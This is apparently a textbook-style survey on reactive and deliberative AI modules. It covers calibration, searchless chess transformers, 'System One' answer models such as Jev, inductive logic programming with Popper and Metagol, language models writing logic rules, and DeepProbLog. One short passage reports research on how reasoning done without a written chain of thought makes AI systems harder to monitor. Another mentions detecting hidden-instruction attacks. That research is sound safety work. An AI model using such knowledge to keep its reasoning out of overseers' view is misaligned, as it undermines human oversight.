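The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The network is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one. Its average confidence over all 100 photographs is 0.81 and its accuracy is 0.82, so comparing only these two figures would have hidden both errors. Opposite errors can also cancel out within a bin, so the result depends on where the bins begin and end.

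A low ECE doesn't make a module useful. If a test set has equal numbers of each digit, a network that assigns each digit a probability of 0.1 for every photograph is right 10% of the time and has an ECE of zero. Forecasters therefore want probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as calibration allows. Modern neural classifiers are usually poorly calibrated after training. The standard remedy is to use some labelled examples to fit a curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies.

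### Chess without search

Chess gives a better idea of how much a single pass can do, because good play seems to require looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a transformer to play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which took about 8,864 days of computing. The transformer, which had 270 million weights in 16 layers, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone, an example of distillation.

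To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. None of these runs depends on another, so they could all run at once, and the player is still reactive by the test of dependent steps.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training data, reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings: people resign lost positions that programs play on, programs may punish tactical slips more severely, and the two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings are hard to compare. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network found the whole solution in 95.4% of cases and Stockfish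 in 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation explains little of the network's success.

Search still adds a lot. In the team's tournament, one network from the Leela Chess Zero project had a rating of 2418 by itself and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 simulations per move. A player rated 440 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the available points.

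The team also compared smaller networks that had the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with 8 solved 79.5%, the one with 16 solved 81.3% and the one with 32 solved 79.5%. A network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2, so accuracy didn't rise steadily with depth. One would expect the gain from 2 to 16 layers if the layers carry out successive steps of a calculation, but it doesn't prove that the network searches internally.

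The network sometimes drew or even lost games it had been winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another. For the games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all seemed certain to win, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

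A single pass can do better than these figures. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes transformers adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these models play better than their own at a similar size and need less computation.

### Language models that answer at once

A language model also works in a single pass when it must give its answer as the next token, with no chain of thought. How much it can solve this way depends heavily on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also help.

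Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ))

Here p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. If the link to unwritten reasoning holds across companies, published perplexities would also give a rough idea of how much each model can do in one pass.

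So the number of steps a single pass can handle is not permanently fixed. The theoretical depth limit applies to problems that grow without bound, while better pretraining can increase the size of problem a model solves. OpenAI studied the question because people monitor AI systems partly by reading their chains of thought, and a model that needs fewer written steps leaves less to read. OpenAI treats unwritten reasoning as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, and expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

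### System One decision models

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that answers questions without generating text. Its developers call models of this kind System One models. Such a model receives a description of a situation s, a question q and a fixed set of possible answers C, and returns a probability for each answer, with the probabilities summing to 1. Jev accepts three types of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a position on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, and a yes-or-no question. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists similar models from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts much older text classifiers in the same category. Unlike most of those classifiers, Jev can answer a new question written in ordinary words without being retrained.

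An ordinary language model can do the same job. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave each possible answer a letter and ran the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B once per question, with thinking turned off. They took the probability that the model assigned to each permitted letter as the next token, then rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. Qwen typically put 99.7% of its probability on permitted letters, so rescaling changed its values very little.

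Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of 37 public datasets and higher than Gemma on all 37. Its accuracy was 95–99% at judging whether a film review is positive, choosing how an everyday scene continues and answering multiple-choice school science questions. Accuracy was lower on tasks that required close reading. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 81.4% to 67.7% over three rounds of increasingly tricky examples, and Jev solved only 35.0% of a set of short mystery stories.

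Jev's result on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, is hard to interpret. Jev did better on questions that involve calculation than on the rest, while both open models did worse on them. Deußer and colleagues checked for simple memorisation and found none, but could not rule out that Jev had learned particular questions with their answers. Jev may also use more than one pass. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) marks both Jev and OpenAI's competing service as "not disclosed" on whether they reason before answering. Models with public weights give firmer evidence about what a single pass can do.

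Li and colleagues tested 21 models on 2,919 tasks in 11 domains, from recognising emotions to operating websites. Their main score is based mostly on the hardest tasks in each domain. The best System One models, GLiDE and KnowLine-31B, both have public weights and scored about ten points below GPT-6 Luna, which reasoned before answering. All the System One models with public weights took less than 0.3 seconds per task on a single processor, which was tens of times faster than Luna. The price difference can be just as large. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of System One models that choose actions one after another, the 65,228 decisions cost $8.79 with Jev and $642 with GPT-6.1.

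### Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

TypeSafe AI describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated, but independent tests have had mixed results. Rafe and Das used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes in Texas, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep. They screened 499,500 reports, asked 27 questions about 195,857 of them and compared a sample of the answers with 2,416 human judgements. Jev achieved an F₁ score of 0.908, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. One leading language model scored 0.059 higher, and another did about as well as Jev.

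Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but were too high overall, so an agency that added them up would have overestimated how common the events were. Recalibration on the human judgements reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. No correction can remove all the error, because Jev gives probabilities to only two decimal places and several of the events are too rare to express on that scale. One of the two language models was calibrated as delivered and the other was not, so poor calibration is not limited to models that answer without generating text.

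*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tests Jev on 365 items with exactly known probabilities. Each item contains enough information to work out the probability of some event, for instance by stating it or by giving counts. The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's probability and the true one. Jev averaged 0.918 on yes-or-no questions, but only 0.764 when it had to choose between the options "True" and "False", although the two questions mean the same.

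Porcedda's explanation is that Jev has a third, hidden answer, "uncertain", which it drops when it must choose between true and false. Suppose it would give 0.40 to true, 0.37 to uncertain and 0.23 to false. Without the middle answer, the probability of true becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.63. A program that acts whenever the probability of true exceeds 0.5 would then act when it shouldn't. A correction based on this idea raised the average score from 0.764 to 0.880, but Porcedda accepts that other internal processes could produce the same distortion.

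Deußer and colleagues found almost the reverse. On their datasets, Jev's probabilities for multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, but its yes-or-no probabilities often needed a cut-off other than 0.5. In a test of detecting attempts to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions, a cut-off of 0.5 raised no false alarms but missed half the attacks, even though Jev almost always ranked attacks above harmless text.

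The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Deußer and colleagues tested whether Jev's confidence matched how often it was right on ordinary questions with definite answers. Porcedda tested whether Jev could reproduce a probability that followed from the information it was given. A model's calibration depends on the type of question and the source of examples, so anyone who wants to rely on the probabilities has to measure it again for each new use.

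### Unfamiliar inputs, confident errors and long tasks

If someone shows the digit network a photograph of the letter B, its ten probabilities still add up to 1, and it may well classify the letter as an 8 with high confidence. Softmax has no built-in output for "none of these". Adding one as an extra option helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 150 categories of customer request and an extra option for anything else, it recognised 77.6% of the requests that belonged to no category. All three of their models also did worse on another kind of unfamiliar input, languages with little text to learn from.

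Li and colleagues tested for this weakness by showing each question with and without the correct option and checking whether the model gave a higher probability to "no correct answer" when that option was missing. They also shuffled the options 12 times and counted how often the model kept its original choice. A model that keeps its choice among four options 85% of the time, where random picks would agree 25% of the time, has a stability of (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.8. JevAny-27B ranked first of 18 System One models on the two tests combined but eighth on the tasks themselves.

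Shuffling the options can make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so overall accuracy can hide the damage. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that reordering the options turned many more initially correct decisions wrong than asking again in the same order did. Voting across several orders helped Jev only a little. When Jev chose the same wrong answer every time (in De Neys's terms, a strong intuition with no rival), there was no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

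Tasks with many dependent steps are hard for the model even when it can run once for every step. Deußer and colleagues had Jev choose each action in several text-based games. In blackjack, where the best action depends on the cards in view, it chose correctly 90% of the time. It completed only 35% of simulated household tasks and often repeated actions that had had no effect. Qwen, which had trailed Jev on most of the single questions, completed 54.5% of the same tasks. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole. Accuracy on separate decisions is therefore a poor guide to success over a whole sequence.

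Reasoning before each action doesn't remove the problem. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, reasons first and answered nearly all of their mathematics questions correctly. But its score on website tasks fell from 98% at the easiest level to 53% at the hardest.

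## Deliberative modules and how their rules are induced from examples

A logic program handles long chains of steps much better than a learned reactive module does. If its facts and rules are true, every conclusion a solver derives from them is also true, however many steps the derivation takes. Experts can write the rules by hand, which is slow, or a program can search for rules that fit a set of examples. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a field Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, studies this kind of search.

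*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives the standard form of the problem. A learner receives background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative examples. It has to find a set of rules H, the hypothesis, that meets two conditions:

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The symbol ∪ joins two sets of statements, and ⊨ means "entails", so that e must be true whenever everything on the left is true. The background knowledge and the rules together must entail every positive example and no negative one. As with the number pairs earlier, a program that only lists the positive examples would pass, so many learners either forbid rules that name individuals or look for the shortest program that fits.

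### Learning what an ancestor is

Suppose that Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben of Cara, and Cara of Dan. The background knowledge consists of three facts:

parent(ann, ben), parent(ben, cara), parent(cara, dan)

Here "parent" is a predicate, the name of a property or relation. The learner has to define a new predicate, "ancestor". Four people form 16 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. The six pairs in which the first person is an ancestor of the second are the positive examples. The other ten, such as Ben and Ann or Cara and Cara, are the negative examples.

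Popper, a system introduced by Cropper and Morel in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), can solve this. It repeatedly generates a candidate program, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into constraints on later candidates. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The four candidates below show how a search might go. The arrow means "if" and a comma means "and".

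| Candidate program | Positives covered (of 6) | Negatives covered (of 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y) | 3 | 0 | Too specific |
| ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(W, Y) | 6 | 3 | Too general |
| ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y); ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y) | 5 | 0 | Too specific |
| ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y); ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y) | 6 | 0 | Solution |

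A program that defines ancestors as parents misses half the positive examples. Popper therefore rules out every specialisation of this program, such as the rule that X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of somebody. Adding a condition can only remove pairs, so it can't supply the missing ones.

The candidate in the second row makes anyone with a child an ancestor of anyone with a parent. This covers all the positive examples, but it also makes Cara an ancestor of her father, Ben. Popper now rules out the candidate's generalisations, which include every program that contains this rule alongside others. Adding rules can only add pairs, so Cara would still be classed as Ben's ancestor.

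The rules for parents and grandparents together cover every pair except Ann and Dan. A third rule for great-grandparents would cover that pair, but the program in the last row is shorter. It is recursive, meaning that it uses "ancestor" to define "ancestor". To show that Ann is an ancestor of Dan, a solver moves from Ann to her child Ben, then to Ben's child Cara, and finds that Cara is Dan's parent.

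The same two rules work for an ancestor forty generations back, but the derivation takes about forty steps. By step count, the program is therefore deliberative, while a rule for grandparents is reactive because it always needs the same few steps. The search that found the program was also deliberative, because each failure produced a constraint that shaped the next attempt.

Popper recognises generalisations and specialisations by comparing the text of the rules, using a test known as subsumption. A rule C₁ subsumes a rule C₂ if some replacement θ of its variables turns C₁ into part of C₂:

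C₁θ ⊆ C₂

For example, "ancestor if parent" subsumes "ancestor if parent and something else". A rule that subsumes another also entails it, and Cropper and Morel use this to prove that the two kinds of constraint never remove a correct program. Some rules entail others without subsuming them, so Popper misses some chances to prune. It can't test for entailment instead, because no algorithm can decide entailment for every pair of rules.

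### How fast the search grows

Pruning matters because even tiny problems have a huge number of candidates. Suppose that d₁ predicates may appear in a rule's conclusion and d₂ in its conditions, that each predicate takes up to a arguments, and that a rule has at most v variables and m conditions. Cropper and Morel show that the number of possible rules is then at most

R = d₁vᵃ · [C(d₂vᵃ, 1) + … + C(d₂vᵃ, m)]

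and the number of programs with up to n rules is at most

C(R, 1) + … + C(R, n)

where C(x, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from x. For "ancestor", with four variables, two conditions and two rules, R is 8,448 and the number of programs is about 36 million. Many of them differ only in the names of their variables, so the bound is loose. But if the background knowledge had eight more relations, such as "sibling" or "neighbour", the bound would rise to about 21 billion, although none of the eight would help.

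A learner needs the right amount of background knowledge. It cannot define "ancestor" without a predicate for "parent" unless it invents one, but if it is given hundreds of irrelevant predicates, it may never find the right program. Cropper and Dumančić note that people have usually chosen the predicates by hand, and that critics often criticize the whole field for this. A learner can also add the programs it has learned to its background knowledge, which makes harder programs easier to express but enlarges later searches.

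### Rule templates

The search shrinks dramatically if the learner knows beforehand what shape the rules will have. A rule template, or metarule, is a rule with blanks in place of the predicates. Three common ones are:

- Identity: P(A, B) ← Q(A, B)
- Chain: P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B)
- Tail recursion: P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), P(C, B)

The letters P, Q and R stand for any predicates. Replacing them in the chain template with "grandparent", "parent" and "parent" gives the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent.

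Meta-interpretive learning fills in rule templates while it tries to prove the positive examples. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad developed the method for two-argument relations in *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog* (2015), and Metagol is the best-known system that uses it. To prove a statement, Metagol first looks for a fact or rule that yields it, as an ordinary solver does. If there is none, an ordinary solver fails, but Metagol tries the templates and records how it filled in the blanks.

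Given the identity and tail-recursion templates, Metagol could learn "ancestor" from two positive examples. It starts with Ann and Ben. No known rule mentions ancestors, so it tries the identity template, with "ancestor" for P. Ann is a parent of Ben, so it fills Q with "parent". It then takes Ann and Cara. The new rule doesn't apply, and no relation in the background knowledge links the two directly, so the identity template fails. Tail recursion requires somebody, C, to whom Ann is related and who is an ancestor of Cara. Ben fits, because Ann is his parent and the first rule makes him an ancestor of Cara. The two filled templates are the program that Popper found. Metagol then checks the negative examples, and if the program covers any of them, it goes back and tries a different proof.

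*Logical reduction of metarules* (2019) gives a bound on the number of programs that templates allow. With p predicates, k templates of at most m conditions each, and n rules, it is

(pᵐ⁺¹k)ⁿ

For "ancestor", this is (2³ × 2)² = 256, against the 36 million without templates. The formula also shows which changes are most expensive.

| Change to the "ancestor" problem | Largest number of programs |
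|---|---|
| Two predicates, two templates, two rules | 256 |
| Twice as many templates | 1,024 |
| Twice as many predicates | 16,384 |
| Twice as many rules | 65,536 |

Program length has the largest effect because n is the outer exponent. This is the main reason ILP systems have done well at finding short, elegant programs and badly at finding long ones.

Templates save a lot of work by excluding many possible programs, but they sometimes exclude the correct one. Without a tail recursion template, a learner defining "ancestor" would need separate rules for parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and so on. It would also need examples at every distance, and its program would miss any ancestor further back than those in the examples. The examples would not show that a template was missing. Choosing templates for a new problem remains difficult, according to Cropper and Dumančić, although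 researchers have found small general sets for some kinds of program.

The standard set of templates listed in *Meta-Interpretive Learning as Metarule Specialisation* (2021) covers rules with at most two conditions, in which every predicate takes two arguments. These templates suit family trees but not arithmetic, where "3 + 5 = 8" is naturally written as a relation among three numbers. Popper needs no templates and accepts predicates with any number of arguments, but this makes its search space far larger.

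### Inventing new predicates

Some definitions are awkward without a concept that nobody has supplied. Suppose the background knowledge contains "mother" and "father" but not "parent". A learner can still define "grandparent", but it needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. With a new predicate it needs only three:

new(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)

new(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)

grandparent(X, Z) ← new(X, Y), new(Y, Z)

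A person would recognise "new" as "parent", but the learner uses it only as an arbitrary label for a relation that makes the program shorter. Creating a predicate that appears in neither the background knowledge nor the examples is called predicate invention. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has argued that inventing high-level concepts automatically is the most important step still needed for human-level AI.

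Most early attempts at predicate invention failed. Cropper and Dumančić describe three difficulties: deciding when to invent a predicate, how many arguments to give it, and whether it is worth keeping. Metagol handles all three with simple restrictions. It first searches for a program with one rule and no new predicates, then two rules and up to one new predicate, then three rules and up to two, and so on. "Parent" appears because no program with fewer than three rules fits the examples. The templates fix the number of arguments, and a new predicate is worth keeping if it makes the program shorter.

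Invention also makes up for restrictive templates. The chain template has room for two conditions, but "great-grandparent" needs three parent links in a row. Metagol can invent a predicate that covers two of the links and chain it with "parent" to cover the third. *Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Dyadic Datalog* (Muggleton and Lin, 2013) showed that rules of this restricted form can express anything a Turing machine can compute if there is no limit on the number of symbols. So a good set of small templates doesn't limit what can be expressed in principle, but it does in practice, because inventing a predicate adds that predicate and at least one rule to the search, and these are the two changes in the table that increase the search the most.

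### Mistakes in the data

Metagol and the first version of Popper require a program that fits every example, so one wrong label can seriously distort what they learn. If somebody marked Ann and Dan as a negative example, the recursive program would no longer fit, and Popper would return the program in the third row of the earlier table, which defines an ancestor as a parent or grandparent, with no sign that anything was wrong. Other ILP systems tolerate such mistakes by accepting a program that fits most of the examples, and Cropper and Dumančić call it a misconception that ILP cannot handle mislabelled examples.

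Mistakes in the background knowledge are harder to deal with. Most systems treat every fact in B as certainly true or certainly false. But if a network extracts the facts from photographs, some will be wrong, and B can't record the network's probabilities. Some recent systems connect the network and the rule learner more closely. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns rules from unlabelled images and uses a language model to name the predicates it invents.

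### Language models as rule writers

Language models can avoid most of the search. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, contrast the "hard" search space of ILP, which a developer defines explicitly, with the "soft" one of a language model, which depends on the wording of a prompt. They gave language models an existing logic program and a few examples it got wrong, and asked for rules to repair the program.

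Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, removed the existing program. Each of nine language models started with an empty file and had an hour to fill it with rules. The rules were in the language of answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that are consistent with all the rules. The model could read 100 training examples, edit its file and run the solver on any training example to compare the result with the correct answer. The team then scored the finished program, or theory, on 200 new questions. They ran each model three times on each of three datasets:

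- CLEVR has questions about computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.
- GQA has questions about real photographs.
- CLEVRER has questions about short videos of colliding objects, including what would have happened without one of them.

The datasets' annotations supplied each scene as a list of facts and each question as a sequence of operations, so the models did not have to process images or interpret English. For "Is the frisbee yellow?", the facts would include an object of class "frisbee" with the colour yellow, and the operations would be to select the frisbee and then check its colour. The models had to write general rules that define "select", "check" and every other operation. The scores therefore measure how well the deliberative module works when the reactive module makes no mistakes.

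| Average score (%) | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 41.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 85.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.2 | 85.0 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory written by people | 100 | 77.5 | None available |

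The zeros for the two gpt-oss models are weak evidence that they cannot write rules, because the larger one stopped after one or two actions without editing the file, and the smaller one mostly issued commands in a format the software rejected. Qwen3.5-9B did write rules, but usually with syntax errors that kept the solver from running them.

GPT-5's low score on GQA came partly from questions that its theory did not cover. It wrote 65 rules on average, compared with 175 for Sonnet and 343 for Opus. The solver may even have hurt its performance, since GPT-5 scored 50.2% on GQA when it wrote the whole theory in one attempt with no feedback. Sonnet needed feedback, since in one attempt without it, Sonnet scored 60.7% on CLEVR and none of its GQA theories would run.

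The large improvement over the human-written theory on GQA needs some qualification. One of Sonnet's theories, which answered all 200 questions correctly, contains a long list of facts about the world and about English, such as that a laptop is a device, that "he" can refer to a man or a boy, and that the plural of "horse" is "horses". For open-ended questions, a theory was scored as correct if the right answer was among those it derived, so deriving both "horse" and "horses" lost no points. For yes-or-no questions, deriving both answers counted as a mistake.

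### A language model inside Popper's loop

*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison with ILP. The system keeps Popper's cycle of generating, testing and constraining, but a language model writes the candidate rules, three at a time. An interpreter for Prolog, the classic logic programming language, tests them on the examples. If all three fail, the model receives a description of the failure and some of the examples its best candidate got wrong. If a rule covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps it and asks the model for rules that cover the remaining positives.

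Benterki and colleagues tried three language models on 30 tasks from Popper's test suite, including list processing, game rules and robot strategies. All three models and Popper solved every task.

| | Average rounds, original names | Average rounds, meaningless names | Average time, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | Unaffected by names | 82 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 seconds |
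| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 seconds |

The language models needed fewer rounds but more time, because each round took far longer. They also worked without the limits on variables, conditions and rules that Popper needs to keep its search manageable. But Popper guarantees that its answer is the shortest program within those limits, and that if it finds nothing, no such program exists. The language models offer neither guarantee, and another attempt might succeed after one fails.

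### Induction or recall

Popper can find a program only by searching for it, whereas a language model can also draw on its training text, which may include textbook definitions, similar programs and even the solutions to these tasks. A recalled rule is as useful as an induced one when it fits the problem, but recall will help little with a problem unlike anything in the training data.

To test for this, Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a meaningless label such as p₁. A model that recognised a family tree only by the word "parent" would then fail. As the table shows, without the names the models needed between 1.4 and 1.7 times as many rounds but still solved all 30 tasks.

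This rules out only the crudest kind of recall, because changing a relation's label doesn't hide what the relation does. If p₁ always links a list to its first element, a model can work out that p₁ means "first element" and then recall a standard program for the task. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have done at least the first step. In eight of the ten list-processing tasks with meaningless names, it replaced the labelled relations with Prolog's built-in notation for the first element and the rest of a list. Working out a label's meaning from examples is a kind of induction, but the model may then recall the program rather than induce it.

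One task gives fairly clear evidence of recall. Its target was Andersen's analysis, a standard method for working out which memory locations a program variable might refer to. The task had no negative examples, so an overly general program would have passed as easily as the right one. Popper returned rules that relied on coincidences in the data, while Gemini wrote the four textbook rules on its first attempt. The examples could not have singled out those rules, so Gemini must have favored them because of its training. GPT-5.4 Pro damaged a correct rule while trying to shorten it, and there was no negative example to expose the mistake.

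The theories for questions about images draw on both the examples and the models' prior knowledge. A model can't have learned from 100 examples alone that a laptop is a device, so such rules must rest on what it already knew. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues point out that some of Sonnet's rules have the same form as the human-written ones under a different predicate name, though Sonnet had no access to the human version during the test. This similarity is harder to interpret, because Sonnet might have seen that version in training, but the format of the questions also leaves few sensible ways to write such a rule. Copying can't explain the whole result, since three of the models beat the human-written theory on GQA by 15 to 21 points.

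Benterki and colleagues accept that pretraining may give their system an advantage and regard it as part of the design. They also concede that the perfect scores partly reflect the choice of Popper's own tasks, whose solutions averaged fewer than three rules. An earlier study they cite found that language models do well on simple theories but struggle when a rule has to link many relations in a row. A more demanding test would use relations invented after the models' training ended, and programs too long to find with a few lucky guesses.

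## Training a neural network and a logic program together

Popper and the language models learned rules from clean symbols. The digit-adding task provides only photographs of digits and their totals, so the network can learn about individual digits only through the program. The easiest case is when people can write the program beforehand, as they can for addition.

### Learning digits from their sum

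Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, presented a programming language for this case. DeepProbLog builds on ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities, and lets a neural network supply those probabilities. A single rule is enough to add two photographs X and Y:

addition(X, Y, Z) ← digit(X, M), digit(Y, N), Z = M + N

This is ordinary logic except that "digit" is a neural predicate. To find out whether X shows a 3, the solver runs the network on X and uses the softmax probability of 3.

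Suppose the network gives the first photograph a probability of 0.8 of being the digit 1 and 0.2 of being the digit 2. It gives the second a probability of 0.3 of being 1 and 0.7 of being 2. The two photographs have four possible combinations of digits.

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 3 |
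| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 4 |

The total is 3 with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. In general, the probability of an answer y, given the photographs x, is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x)

where the sum runs over every set of digit labels z from which the program derives y.

If the correct total is 3, training should raise 0.62 towards 1. Write a₁ and a₂ for the first photograph's probabilities of being a 1 and a 2, and b₁ and b₂ for the second's. Then P(3) = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, and its derivatives for the first photograph are

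∂P/∂a₁ = b₂ = 0.7 and ∂P/∂a₂ = b₁ = 0.3

Extra probability on 1 helps more than the same amount on 2, because the second photograph is probably a 2. Training normally works with the logarithm of P and adjusts the scores that go into softmax. The derivative of ln P(3) with respect to the score for digit k then takes a simple form:

P(k | the total is 3) − P(k)

For the digit 1 in the first photograph, the derivative is 0.56/0.62 − 0.8, or about 0.10, so its score goes up. For the digit 2 in the second photograph, it is about 0.20. Labelling the first photograph directly as a 1 would have given a derivative of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the total acts as a less definite label. If every score moved by its derivative, P(3) would rise from 0.62 to 0.68.

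Some totals give the network more information than others. A network that initially gives every digit a probability of 0.1 learns nothing from a total of 9, since all ten digits remain equally likely. But a total of 0 can come only from two zeros, and a total of 18 only from two nines. Once the network recognises some digits, more totals become informative.

DeepProbLog calculates these derivatives for any program. It collects all the ways to derive the answer into a diagram of "and" and "or" nodes, multiplies probabilities at the "and" nodes and adds them at the "or" nodes. Each probability is paired with its derivative, so that (p, p′) times (q, q′) gives (pq, p′q + pq′), the ordinary product rule. The logic side doesn't use the network's weights. It passes back the derivatives for the ten digit probabilities, and standard network training uses them to adjust the weights. The program can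 also have its own adjustable probabilities. In one example, a player wins if at least one of two coins lands heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network learns to tell heads from tails, and the program learns the share of red balls, from wins and losses alone.

For the digit task, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, which received both photographs side by side and chose among the 19 possible totals. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. A second network, which processed the photographs separately with shared weights, did better than the first but worse than DeepProbLog. After a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers, using the digit reader it had trained on single-digit sums. Accuracy was somewhat lower, because misreading just one of the six digits is enough to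 make the total wrong.

DeepProbLog can also learn missing parts of a program. In a sorting task, Manhaeve and colleagues supplied the sorting procedure but had a network learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error, whereas differentiable Forth, an earlier system of the same kind, scored about 21%.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ten photographs have ten billion combinations of digits, and no known method can sum over such combinations quickly for every program. For addition, it is enough to keep one probability for each possible running total and update the list after each photograph, which takes about 4,000 multiplications. DeepProbLog looks for such shortcuts when it builds its diagram, but how many it finds depends on the program.

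*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepProbLog with designs that make other compromises. The semantic loss uses the same sum over combinations, but as a training penalty on a network that predicts both the digits and the total. The trained network runs without the program, so it is fast but can break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This avoids the sum over combinations, but logically equivalent rules can have different effects. For example, if "and" means multiplication and A is true to degree 0.5, then "A and A" is true only to degree 0.25.

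### Right answers from wrong labels

In all these designs, a network can produce perfect answers without having learned what its labels are supposed to mean. Researchers call such failures reasoning shortcuts, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave a systematic account of them.

The simplest example uses photographs of 0s and 1s and the program "exclusive-or", which returns 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. The mistake appears only when somebody reuses the network with a different program, such as "and", which returns 1 only if both digits are 1.

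| Photographs show | Network reads | Exclusive-or: correct answer | Exclusive-or: system's answer | And: correct answer | And: system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More photographs would not help, since the swapped labels give the right answer for every possible pair. The program is correct and complete, but it allows both the intended labels and the swapped ones, and nothing in the training data favours the intended ones.

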